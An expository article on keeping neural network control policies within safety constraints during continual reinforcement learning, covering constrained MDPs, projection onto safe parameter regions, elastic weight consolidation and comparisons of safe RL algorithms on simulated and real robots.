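# Enforcing safety constraints during continual learning of neural network policies

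## What does it mean to keep a learning policy inside a safe region?

A policy is the rule an agent, such as a robot, uses to choose actions from what it observes. Today the rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These are usually written θ, and learning means changing them. When a policy keeps learning after deployment, an update that helps it adapt to new conditions may also destroy its earlier safe behaviour. One family of methods guards against this by identifying a region of parameter values whose policies are safe and keeping θ inside that region at every update.

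Suppose a robot arm lifts parcels onto a belt. Its motor torque is θ1 times the remaining distance minus θ2 times the current speed, so θ1 sets how hard the arm pushes towards its target and θ2 sets how hard it brakes. These two numbers, which control engineers call gains, are the whole policy. Engineers tuned them for one-kilogram parcels. When five-kilogram parcels arrive, the arm sags and lags, and a person or an algorithm has to retune the gains. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives a payload's unknown mass distribution as an example of what a robot's designers may not know beforehand. A neural network controller, by contrast, has thousands of parameters or more, and nobody can say what any one of them is for.

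### Reward, cost and the safe region

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that finds policies by trial and error, describes the arm's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of states (the arm's angle and speed), actions (torques), the probabilities of passing from one state to another under each action, and a reward at every step, say a point for each parcel delivered on time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner looks for the θ with the highest expected return,

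J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing so far stops the arm from being punctual by slamming parcels down. A constrained Markov decision process therefore adds a cost and a limit d. Let the cost be 1 at every step where the force on a parcel exceeds what the parcel can bear, and 0 otherwise, and let J_C(θ) be the expected discounted sum of these costs. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the feasible policies as those whose expected costs all stay within their limits. In terms of parameters, the same condition gives the safe region

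K = {θ : J_C(θ) ≤ d},

and the task is to make J(θ) as large as possible without leaving K.

One could instead add a penalty for unsafe behavior to the reward, but the learner would discover the penalty only by behaving unsafely. *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*, by Thomas, Dabney and colleagues, showed this on a simulated balancing robot with two gains to learn. The best gains lay inside the safe region, and the heavy penalty for falling drove an unconstrained learner back there, but only after it had fallen, four times in one of the trials. A learner held to a conservative estimate of the region never fell and also converged to gains within the safe region.

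The form of the constraint matters because an expected cost is an average over runs. Without discounting, an arm that crushes one parcel in every run has the same expected cost as an arm that crushes a hundred parcels in one run out of a hundred. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of stating the constraint. Some bound the probability that anything goes wrong during a run, and the strictest require every step to stay within its limit with probability one. These formulations are related but not interchangeable. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so if the expected number is below 0.05, the probability is too. But a low probability does not guarantee a low expected number. If one run in fifty goes wrong and has forty unsafe steps, the probability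 is 0.02 while the expected number is 0.8.

### Learning that does not stop

Continual reinforcement learning concerns agents whose tasks or surroundings change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) treats it as the same thing as lifelong reinforcement learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the setting in which "the best agents never stop learning". In such a setting, an arm that settled permanently on one pair of gains would perform worse than an arm that kept adjusting them.

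The danger in constant adjustment is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier behaviour through training on something new. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) sets a testable limit on this loss. On each earlier task, the present policy's expected return must not fall more than a tolerance ε below the return of the best policy found when that task was current. The policy must also meet the cost limits for the present task and all earlier ones. After retuning for five kilograms, then, the arm must still lift one-kilogram parcels nearly as well as it did, and it must respect the force limit with both. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other, since an arm may forget a great deal and become slow with light parcels yet remain safe, or keep all its speed and begin to crush them. Each load also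 has its own safe region, because the same gains produce different forces with different weights, so a proof about the one-kilogram region does not apply to five kilograms.

A policy can lose old behaviour through conflicting objectives as well as through forgetting. Suppose one customer wants parcels moved fast, another wants them moved gently, and the arm's observations do not show whose parcel it is holding. The same observation then calls for incompatible actions, and protecting the weights will not help. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes this interference from forgetting. The opposite failure to forgetting is loss of plasticity, in which the changes left by earlier learning make the agent less and less able to learn anything further. Freezing θ would prevent forgetting but also stop all further learning, which is why *A Survey of Continual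 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats stability and plasticity as a trade-off. The 2026 paper also warns that testing only at the end of each task can miss forgetting that comes and goes between tests. This gap is serious when the forgotten behaviour is a safety constraint, because relearning the constraint does not repair a parcel that the arm crushed in the meantime.

### Returning to the nearest safe point

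Suppose the engineers know that the arm keeps to its force limit exactly when θ1 + θ2 ≤ 2. The number is invented, but the form of the constraint is realistic. In a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a controller that moves a simulated human arm by electrically stimulating its muscles. They limited the summed sizes of certain pairs of gains to limit the forces on the upper arm bone.

The learning algorithm now tries out heavy parcels and proposes the gains (3, 1). Their sum is 4, so the proposal lies outside K. Projection replaces it with the nearest point of K, and which point is nearest depends on how distance is measured.

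Under Euclidean distance, the point of K closest to (3, 1) minimizes (3 − θ1)² + (1 − θ2)². It lies on the boundary, where θ1 + θ2 = 2. The shortest path there reduces both gains by the same amount, 1, which gives (2, 0).

If errors in θ2 count four times as much, the quantity to minimise becomes (3 − θ1)² + 4(1 − θ2)². At the minimum, a further small reduction in either gain must increase this quantity by the same amount, so 3 − θ1 = 4(1 − θ2). The excess of 2 therefore splits into a reduction of 1.6 in θ1 and 0.4 in θ2, and the arm's gains end at (1.4, 0.6).

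Both points satisfy the constraint, so the choice of distance determines which safe policy the learner gets. With gains (2, 0), the arm pushes hard and has no braking, so it will overshoot and swing around its target. With gains (1.4, 0.6), it pushes more softly and brakes.

In general, the projection of a proposal y is the point x of K that minimises (y − x)ᵀG(y − x), where the matrix G holds the weights. The identity matrix gives ordinary distance, and a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4 gives the other case above. If K is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), exactly one point is nearest. Thomas and colleagues take G to be the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the probabilities of the policy's actions. The distance then weights parameter changes by how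 much they affect the policy's behaviour.

Thomas and colleagues also found that the projection has to use the same distance as the learning method. Suppose the arm is at (1.4, 0.6) and the reward rises equally fast with either gain, with gradient (1.6, 1.6). Moving along the boundary raises one gain by as much as it lowers the other, which leaves the reward unchanged, so the arm should stay where it is. A natural-gradient method rescales the gradient by the inverse of G, dividing the two components by 1 and 4, so it takes a step of (1.6, 0.4) and arrives at (3, 1). Weighted projection returns the arm to (1.4, 0.6), but Euclidean projection moves it to (2, 0), which doesn't increase the reward. In a small test problem they constructed, a natural-gradient learner with Euclidean projection converged to an inferior point, while learners with a matching projection found the optimum.

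*Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) applies the same scheme, an unconstrained step followed by a projection, to a learner that faces many tasks in turn. All of these methods require knowing the safe region K, which is reasonable when the policy has only two gains. For a neural network, K usually can't be written as a short list of inequalities between weights, and there is no reason to expect it to be convex.

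### Weights, probabilities or motor commands

A safety constraint can act on a policy's parameters or on the probabilities with which it picks actions. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) sorts safety methods partly by where the constraint acts. Limiting the arm's gains constrains the parameters. A constraint on action probabilities might, for instance, forbid the retuned controller to give any torque more than twice the probability that the old controller gave it in the same state. The weights can then change freely as long as the policy's behaviour stays close to the old controller's. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) also works on policies rather than weights. It changes the geometry of the policy space so that the trust region, the neighbourhood of the current policy from which the next one must come, contains only safe policies.

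The remaining option is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and put a filter between the controller and the motor to override dangerous torques at run time. The filter works however the network has changed, which is a real advantage when nobody can describe K. But the arm's safety then depends on the filter. The network itself may have forgotten all of its safe behavior, and Anisimov and colleagues object that filters can mask such forgetting without preventing it.

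Acting on the weights doesn't guarantee safety by itself, either. Elastic weight consolidation, a popular remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but Anisimov and colleagues point out that a sufficiently strong reward can outweigh the penalty. Projection, by contrast, keeps the policy inside K however large the reward is.

### What a guarantee covers

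Some algorithms guarantee only that the final policy is within the limit, and allow violations during learning. That is good enough in a simulator. But an arm that learns on the job handles real parcels with every intermediate pair of gains, so the constraint needs to hold at each update. Achiam and colleagues designed their algorithm for this case, but they prove only that the expected cost after any update exceeds d by at most a bounded amount.

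Guarantees also differ in strength. Brunke and colleagues rank constraints in three levels: those that always hold, those that hold with at least a stated probability, and those that are only encouraged, through a penalty or a limit on an average. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for systems where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car that could collide, and accepts soft constraints in simulation or where the system can recover. But hard constraints require accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour.

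"With high probability" can refer here to chance in how the policy operates or to chance in the data it learns from. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) allows a constraint of the first kind, such as "the robot stays among safe states for the whole episode with probability at least 0.95". The learner has to estimate this probability from a limited number of trial runs, and the estimate may be misleading. The paper's theorem that every update respects the constraint, up to a bounded excess, therefore holds only with a certain probability. The risk of a misleading estimate accumulates over updates. If it is 0.001 at each update, then after 500 updates the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of only one half. Lowering the risk at each update takes relatively few extra trial runs, because the number the theorem requires grows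 only with the logarithm of the inverse of that risk.

A policy's safety can be established before or after an update. An a posteriori check comes after the update, as when engineers retune the arm, test it on a bench and reject the new gains if they fail. An a priori guarantee covers every permitted update before the learner makes it. For example, once the engineers have established that θ1 + θ2 ≤ 2 is enough for safety with light parcels, they can clear (1.4, 0.6) for that load by adding the two gains, without a bench test. Anisimov and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for small neural networks by certifying a whole region of weights around a safe policy.

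Every kind of guarantee covers only the constraint that someone wrote down. The simulator in the muscle-stimulation experiment did not model shoulder dislocation. Without a constraint, the learner settled on gains that reached the target quickly and with little total muscle force, but caused short, large spikes in the forces around the joint. These gains scored better on the learner's objective. The experimenters knew about the risk of dislocation and had added the missing constraint by hand. Other harms are harder to specify. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that human feedback conveys safety constraints poorly when they are conditional or rarely come into play, and many accidents involve constraints of this kind. The parcel arm's cost counts only crushed parcels, so with gains of (2, 0) the arm could swing past its target into a person standing beside the belt and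 still be inside K.

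## Does a safe policy stay safe when it learns something new?

Only a few experiments have measured both what a policy remembers and how safely it behaves as its task changes. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) used two simulated robots that lose limbs: HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with one front leg and one back leg, and Ant, which has four legs. Each robot earns reward for covering ground and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, which never changes. Every million time steps, the robot loses legs or gets them back. The cheetah runs intact, then without its back leg, then intact again, then without its front leg, and so on for eight million steps. The ant loses both back legs or both front legs. The damage had to be this drastic because a single policy could cope with milder changes, such as a different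 mass or friction, so those changes could not test forgetting.

The experimenters compared algorithms that each address half of the problem. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, looks for updates that raise the reward while keeping the expected cost within its limit, but it does nothing to preserve performance on earlier tasks. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small, ignores cost. The experimenters added elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to PPO to reduce forgetting. When the cheetah got its intact body back, the CPO policy's reward started on average 46.6% below where the previous visit had ended, compared with 26.1% for PPO with EWC. But the cheetah trained with PPO and EWC ran as fast as it could, and its total cost per visit was 25,044, compared with 787 for CPO.

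The forgetting figures depend partly on how fast each method learned. CPO learned faster, so it had more performance to lose at each change. The ant trained with PPO and EWC learned so slowly that it did better when it returned to its intact body than it had just before leaving it, which gives a forgetting score of −402%. The high cost isn't a sign of forgetting either, because PPO never taught the cheetah to respect the speed limit, and EWC preserves the policy's behavior whether or not it is safe.

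### How elastic weight consolidation works

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). A large network can perform equally well with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a good solution for the new task somewhere near the old one. After learning task A, which leaves the weights at θ*, the learner trains on task B by minimising

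L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the loss on task B, which falls as the new task's reward rises. The sum pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring. Fᵢ sets the stiffness of the spring on weight i, and λ scales the stiffness of all the springs.

The stiffness depends on how much the old policy's behaviour depends on the weight:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θᵢ)²],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The derivative is taken at θ*, and the average runs over the states the old policy visits and the actions it chooses there. The numbers Fᵢ form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, the same matrix that Thomas and colleagues used for weighted projection. Keeping only the diagonal makes EWC cheap enough for large networks, but it misses pairs of weights that are harmless to change separately and harmful to change together.

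The quadratic form comes from Bayes' rule. The log-probability of the weights given the data of both tasks is log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A), plus a constant. The first term is minus the loss on task B, and the second contains all the information about the weights from task A's data. Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace p(θ|A) with a bell curve centred on θ*, with standard deviation 1/√Fᵢ for weight i. Its logarithm is quadratic in the weights, which gives the penalty.

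On sequences of ten Atari games, a network without EWC never learned to play more than one, and its total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at every game. With EWC it learned several, though its total score was lower than ten separate networks would have achieved. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also added noise to a trained network's weights, only in directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information. This noise should not have affected the score, but it lowered it as much as noise that mimicked the changes EWC allows. They concluded that the method is over-confident about which weights do not matter.

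*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that a common implementation of elastic weight consolidation weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient. Examples that the network already handles well have small gradients, so the method underrates them, even though later training can still worsen the network's performance on them. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies the same problem in classifiers.

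A policy that chooses between discrete actions has a similar weakness. Suppose a robot brakes in front of an obstacle with probability p. The Fisher information about its preference for braking, measured in log-odds, is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when the robot is undecided and 0.001 when it brakes 999 times in 1,000, so EWC protects the robot's most certain choices least. Controllers that draw a continuous torque from a bell curve don't have this problem, because their Fisher information grows as the curve narrows. Wiest's correction divides out the size of the gradient, and raised accuracy on one image benchmark by 2 percentage points over EWC. The tests covered classification, segmentation, language, forecasting and diffusion, but no control policies.

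A safe policy also produces little data about danger. Coursey and colleagues, in their 2025 experiments, estimated Fᵢ from the last 20 episodes on each task. If the cheetah stays well below the speed limit by then, those episodes contain few states near the limit, so EWC may not protect the weights that determine how the cheetah behaves there.

### Why a strong reward can override the penalty

The parcel arm stays within its force limit as long as θ1 + θ2 ≤ 2. Suppose its gains are (1, 0.6) and, with heavier parcels, each unit added to θ1 lowers the new loss by g. The spring on θ1 pulls back with a strength of λF₁ times the distance moved, so θ1 stops after moving g/(λF₁). With λF₁ = 10 and g = 2, θ1 settles at 1.2 and the sum is 1.8, which is safe. With g = 8, θ1 settles at 1.8 and the sum is 2.4, so the arm exceeds its force limit. Doubling λ would bring the sum back to exactly 2, but any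 further increase in g would push it over the limit again.

Making λ very large doesn't solve the problem, because it also blocks harmless learning. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to every weight equally, the network forgot much less of its first task but could not properly learn the second. In 2025 Coursey and colleagues tried six values of λ between 0.5 and 100 on the cheetah. All six reduced forgetting compared with no penalty, but higher values did not reliably reduce it further, and the team chose 10.

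The same λ can also have very different effects depending on how a program computes Fᵢ. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing it on image classification. A shortcut used in popular software libraries needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than exact computation did. On the harder of two benchmarks, accuracy was 84.9% with exact computation, 83.4% with the shortcut and 69.5% without EWC. So EWC clearly helps classifiers remember, but a λ copied from another paper is a poor guide to how strongly EWC will limit changes to a policy.

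### Putting the cost into the reward

An obvious repair is to make the speed limit part of what the policy learns, so that EWC has safe behaviour to preserve. Coursey and colleagues did this in 2025 by subtracting the cost C from the reward,

r′ = r − βC,

and called the result Safe EWC. They set β to 5, the ratio of the highest reward to the highest cost that PPO with EWC had reached. On the intact cheetah, the total cost fell from 25,044 to 680, slightly below CPO's, and the drop in reward on returning to the task was 19.6%. The final reward fell from 4,690 to 2,693, since much of the old reward had come from speeding.

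In April 2026 Coursey and colleagues widened the comparison to eight algorithms and added a third benchmark, Safe Continual World. In it a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the three tasks, with two million steps for each. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, which reaches 90 when the mug lies on its side.

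Two of the added algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, adjust the weight on the cost automatically during training. Experience replay trains on equal parts of old and new data. CF-EWC changes how EWC computes its penalties for moving parameters away from their old values. The table gives averages over all tasks and five training runs. Forgetting is the drop in reward (for the arm, in success rate) between visits to a task, relative to what the policy had gained by learning it. A negative value means the policy did better when it returned to the task.

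| Algorithm | Cheetah: final reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: forgetting | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
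| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | out of memory | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 |

No algorithm does well on reward, memory and safety together. On the cheetah, every policy with a final reward above 2,000 has a total cost above 6,000. On the arm, the policies that usually succeed have the highest costs. The most encouraging result was on the ant, where Safe EWC had a total cost of 312, compared with 801 to 1,010 for CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, with nearly the same reward.

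The table also changes how to interpret the 2025 experiment, which did not include plain PPO. On the cheetah, plain PPO forgot no more than PPO with EWC, and CPO was the outlier. EWC reduced the loss of reward when the back leg was missing but increased it in the other two conditions. The gap between CPO and PPO with EWC is therefore probably due more to the different learning algorithms than to EWC, though EWC helped somewhat on the arm.

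Whether Safe EWC is safer than CPO depends on the task and, it seems, on the run. For the cheetah without its front leg, the 2026 paper reports an average cost of 359 for Safe EWC and 39 for CPO, while the 2025 paper reports 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO. The 359 has a standard deviation of 613, so five runs are too few to tell which method is safer here. For the ant, the CPO results in the two papers match up to rounding, which suggests that the later paper reused the earlier runs.

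Safe EWC sacrificed the most task performance on the arm, where its success rate was 14%. The value of β may explain much of this. A speeding cheetah loses 5 units of reward per step. With the same β, an arm that has knocked the mug over loses 450 per step, and the easiest way to avoid that is to stay away from the mug, which stands between the arm and its goal. The results by task fit this explanation. Safe EWC never closed the drawer, closed the tap 3% of the time and pushed the button 39% of the time. On the button task its total cost was 42,172, five times CPO's. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, pushed the button every time at a cost of 4,296. Safe EWC's low average cost on this benchmark may therefore reflect inactivity more than safe execution of the tasks.

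Coursey and colleagues also tried adding β times the cost to the loss function, leaving the reward unchanged. On the cheetah the cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the added term was too weak relative to the others. But every figure they report for this variant matches PPO with EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the term had no effect on the updates. This would happen if the recorded costs entered the loss as fixed numbers, because they would not vary with θ and their gradient would be zero.

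CF-EWC, short for Cost-Fisher EWC, leaves the reward unchanged and weakens the EWC penalty on changing weights that matter for unsafe behaviour. When computing Fᵢ, it divides each step's contribution by 1 + c, where c is the step's cost. A safe step counts in full, a step above the speed limit counts half, and a step with the mug on its side counts 1/91. Costs stayed close to those of PPO with EWC on all three benchmarks. A weaker penalty lets a weight change more freely, but the direction of the change still depends on the reward, which is higher for faster movement on the cheetah and the ant.

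### Violations at a change of task

Averages over a whole task don't show what happens just after the task changes. When the arm moved from the tap to the button, the CPO policy's cost rose sharply, although the mug and the rule about it stayed the same. The cost rose again when the arm returned to the button later in the sequence. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. On the two running robots, all the methods they plotted violated the speed limit more often at the start of a task, although the limit had not changed.

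The running robots provide weaker evidence of forgetting than the arm does. A cheetah that loses or regains a leg moves differently under the same commands, so its speed can exceed the limit even if the policy has forgotten nothing. The arm's body stays the same, and it had already practiced the button task for two million steps before encountering it again. Safe EWC showed no such spikes, but it also rarely completed the tasks.

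In both studies, the experimenters told the learner when each task began, which is information a deployed robot might not have. EWC needs it because the method stores the old weights and computes the penalties for changing them each time the task changes. Both studies also treated safety as a soft constraint.

### From simulation to a real arm

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combined a safety objective with EWC on real hardware. They first trained a policy for a KUKA robot arm in a simulator that randomly varied conditions such as sensor noise, so that the policy would cope with many possible versions of the arm. The policy then continued learning on the real arm. Both stages used PCRPO, a safe reinforcement learning algorithm that reduces the safety cost when it is too high and raises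 the reward when the cost is well below its limit. In between, PCRPO does both, and when the two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. For the real arm, they added an EWC penalty anchored to the policy from the simulator.

In one test, a robot arm had to grasp a five-centimetre box on a stand without a collision. The policy from the simulator succeeded 20% of the time on the real arm. After 100 episodes of adaptation, it succeeded 60% of the time, and the average cost per step fell from 0.1 to zero. In a simulator that resembled the real arm, success rose from 20% to 40%. These are averages over five training runs, and the arm adapted to only one box position. Josifovski and colleagues report no grasping results for adaptation without EWC or without the safety objective, so it is unclear from this test what either contributed. They also assume that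 the real arm falls within the range of conditions covered by the simulator, and their method cannot detect when the arm falls outside that range.

Josifovski and colleagues tested EWC and the safety objective separately in a simpler task, in which the arm reaches for four targets in turn and the policy adapts to each for 100 episodes. An episode ends with a cost if a joint reaches its safety limit. Policies that adapted to the reward alone learned to speed up, overshot the target and ran into the joint limits, and they did not recover, even when EWC kept their weights near those of a policy trained for safety. With the safety objective but without EWC, the policy kept its average cost within the limit but specialised in the current target and did worse on the others. Only the combination improved on the original policy across all four targets, as measured by reward and cost added together.

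EWC alone did not preserve the constraint, and training on the safety objective alone caused the policy to lose the skill. When the two were combined, EWC delayed safe behavior in cases where the simulator policy performed badly on the real arm, because it penalizes changes to weights that were important in simulation even when those weights produce bad behavior on the arm. A smaller λ would let the policy correct itself sooner, but it would also lose more of what it had learned in simulation, and no value of λ rules out a violation after the next update.

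## How does projection work when the safe region is known?

Projection keeps policies within their safety limits however strong the reward is, unlike the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, but only if someone can write down the safe region. Bou Ammar and colleagues built what they describe as the first safe lifelong learner based on policy gradients. It improves a policy by repeatedly moving the parameters in the direction that lowers an estimated loss. Engineers supply linear limits for each task, and after every update the learner moves the parameters of all the policies it has learned so far back within their limits.

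### A shared basis for many tasks

The learner keeps one policy per task, but the policies have much of their content in common. If αₜ stands for the d parameters of the policy for task t, then

αₜ = L sₜ.

The shared basis L is a d × k matrix, and sₜ is a vector of k coefficients specific to task t. Each column of L is a pattern of parameter values, and the coefficients set how much of each pattern goes into the policy. Learning one task can improve L and so give later tasks a better starting point.

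Sharing a basis also means that learning one task changes the policies for the others. Suppose the parcel arm's basis L has a single column, (1, 0.6). Light parcels have the coefficient 1, so their gains are (1, 0.6), and heavy parcels have the coefficient 1.2, so theirs are (1.2, 0.72). For both loads, the force limit requires the gains to add up to at most 2. After a round on light parcels, L changes to (1.2, 0.6). The light gains now add up to 1.8, which is within the limit, but the heavy gains have become (1.44, 0.72), which add up to 2.16 and exceed it, even though the arm lifted no heavy parcels in that round. The learner therefore has to enforce the limits of every task it has met, not only the current one.

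The limits have the form

Aₜ αₜ ≤ bₜ,

where each row of the d × d matrix Aₜ, together with one entry of bₜ, makes one inequality. For the arm, one row could be θ1 + θ2 ≤ 2 and the other θ2 ≥ 0.5, so that the arm always brakes a little. (In the required form this is −θ2 ≤ −0.5.) Some physical limits translate directly. The arm's torque is a weighted sum of its gains, so a ceiling on the torque in a given state is a linear inequality. A ceiling on how far the arm swings is harder to translate, because each torque changes the state that determines the next torque, and the position after several steps depends on products of the gains. Bou Ammar and colleagues mention torque, acceleration and position as possible subjects of a constraint and leave the choice of Aₜ and bₜ to the application.

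L needs limits of its own. Doubling L and halving every sₜ leaves all the policies as they were, so L could grow or shrink indefinitely without any effect on behaviour. The learner therefore keeps the eigenvalues λ of LLᵀ within

p ≤ λ ≤ q.

These eigenvalues are the squares of the factors by which L stretches the coefficients along its main directions. The upper bound keeps L finite, and the lower bound stops its columns from shrinking to zero or duplicating one another. The paper swaps p and q in some places, but its proof works only with p as the lower bound. LLᵀ cannot satisfy a positive lower bound when k is smaller than d, because a d × d matrix built from k columns then has at least one zero eigenvalue. The bound makes sense for the smaller matrix LᵀL, which the algorithm optimises.

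### Follow the Regularized Leader

Bou Ammar and colleagues treat learning as a game of R rounds. In each round, the learner chooses θ, which here stands for L and all the coefficients together, before seeing that round's loss function. An adversary may choose the loss functions. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed θ in the safe region K.

One obvious strategy, Follow the Leader, always picks the θ that would have done best so far, but this can be unstable, according to *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field. Suppose the learner chooses a number x between −1 and 1 each round, and the loss is −x/2 in the first round and then alternates between x and −x. After the first round, the best choice so far is 1, which gives a loss of 1 in the second round. The best choice so far is then −1, which gives a loss of 1 in the third round, and the pattern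 repeats. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses almost 10,000, while a learner that stayed at 0 would have lost nothing.

Follow the Regularized Leader adds a term that holds the learner back:

θᵣ₊₁ = the θ in K that minimises Ωᵣ(θ) = Ω₀(θ) + η Σⱼ lⱼ(θ).

Here lⱼ is the loss in round j, the sum runs over the r rounds so far, and η sets the weight on these losses. The regulariser Ω₀ is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. In the example, with Ω₀ = x²/2 and η = 0.01, the learner alternates between 0.005 and −0.005 and loses about 50 in total. For their own problem, Bou Ammar and colleagues use Ω₀ = μ₁‖S‖² + μ₂‖L‖², where S contains the coefficients of all tasks, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and μ₁ and μ₂ are weights.

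### From a proposal to the nearest safe point

A round begins with a batch of trajectories, recordings of the states and actions on one task. The loss for that task is

l(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log π(u|x),

summed over every state x and action u in the n trajectories. The theory covers Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a bell curve centred on a weighted sum of features of the state. The parcel arm is such a policy if a little noise is added to its torque, with the distance and the speed as features and the gains as weights. The loss is then, up to constants, the sum of the squared differences between the actions in the recordings and the policy's average actions.

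The learner first minimises Ωᵣ, ignoring K. The loss isn't jointly convex in L and the coefficients sₜ because it depends on their product, L sₜ. But when either factor is fixed, finding the best value of the other is an ordinary least-squares problem. The learner therefore alternates between the two for a set number of iterations to get an unconstrained solution θ̃.

Next comes the projection. Its measure of distance is the Bregman divergence

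B(θ, θ̃) = Ω(θ) − Ω(θ̃) − ∇Ω(θ̃)·(θ − θ̃),

which is the gap at θ between the function Ω and its tangent at θ̃. If Ω is the squared length of a vector, the gap equals the ordinary squared distance. Now let Ω be Ωᵣ, the regulariser plus all the losses so far. At an unconstrained minimum the slope is zero, so the last term vanishes and the divergence is simply the amount by which Ωᵣ rises between θ̃ and θ. The nearest point of K is therefore the point of K with the lowest Ωᵣ, which is exactly the point that Follow the Regularized Leader requires. As long as θ̃ is exact, solving first and projecting afterwards loses nothing.

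But Ωᵣ contains every loss since the first round, which makes this projection expensive. Bou Ammar and colleagues therefore linearise: they replace the newest loss by its tangent at the last constrained solution θ̂ᵣ,

l(θ) ≈ l(θ̂ᵣ) + ∇l(θ̂ᵣ)·(θ − θ̂ᵣ).

A straight line coincides with its own tangent, so linear losses add nothing to the Bregman divergence, and only the regulariser's share remains. The task is now to find the point of K that minimises

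μ₁‖S − S̃‖² + μ₂‖L − L̃‖²,

where S̃ and L̃ make up the unconstrained solution. This is a weighted Euclidean projection like the one that took the arm's gains from (3, 1) to (1.4, 0.6), except that it acts on the basis and the coefficients, from which the gains follow.

The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) calls this scheme the lazy version of mirror descent and notes that it is equivalent to Follow the Regularized Leader for linear losses. In the lazy version, each gradient step starts from the previous unconstrained point, whereas in the agile version it starts from the projected point.

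### Two convex programmes in place of one hard problem

For a single task, the region Aₜαₜ ≤ bₜ is convex in the policy's parameters αₜ, but it is no longer convex when L and sₜ can both vary. For example, if a policy has one parameter, α = L s, and the limit is L s ≤ 1, the pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both meet the limit exactly. Their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), violates it because the product is 1.56. No standard method is guaranteed to find the nearest point in such a set, so Bou Ammar and colleagues again hold one factor fixed while they adjust the other.

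They begin by turning the inequalities into equations with slack variables cₜ ≥ 0, which measure the distance to each limit:

Aₜ L sₜ = bₜ − cₜ.

With gains of (1.4, 0.6), the arm has a slack of 0 on its force limit and 0.1 on its braking limit. The algorithm also caps the length of cₜ at a constant c_max. The cap keeps the policy parameters bounded, but it can exclude policies that lie well inside the limits. For example, if c_max is 1, the cap excludes gains of (0.3, 0.6), because their slack on the force limit is 1.1.

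To update L, the learner holds the coefficients and the slacks fixed and solves a semidefinite programme, which minimises a linear function of a symmetric matrix subject to linear constraints and the condition that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The programme is convex, so solvers can find its global minimum. The unknown is X = LᵀL, and the bounds on L become simple bounds on the eigenvalues of X. However, this change of variable loses information, because a condition on X can fix only the length of αₜ, while the equation above also fixes its direction. For example, the gains (1.4, 0.6) have the same length as gains of about (1.08, 1.08), which add up to 2.15 and break the force limit.

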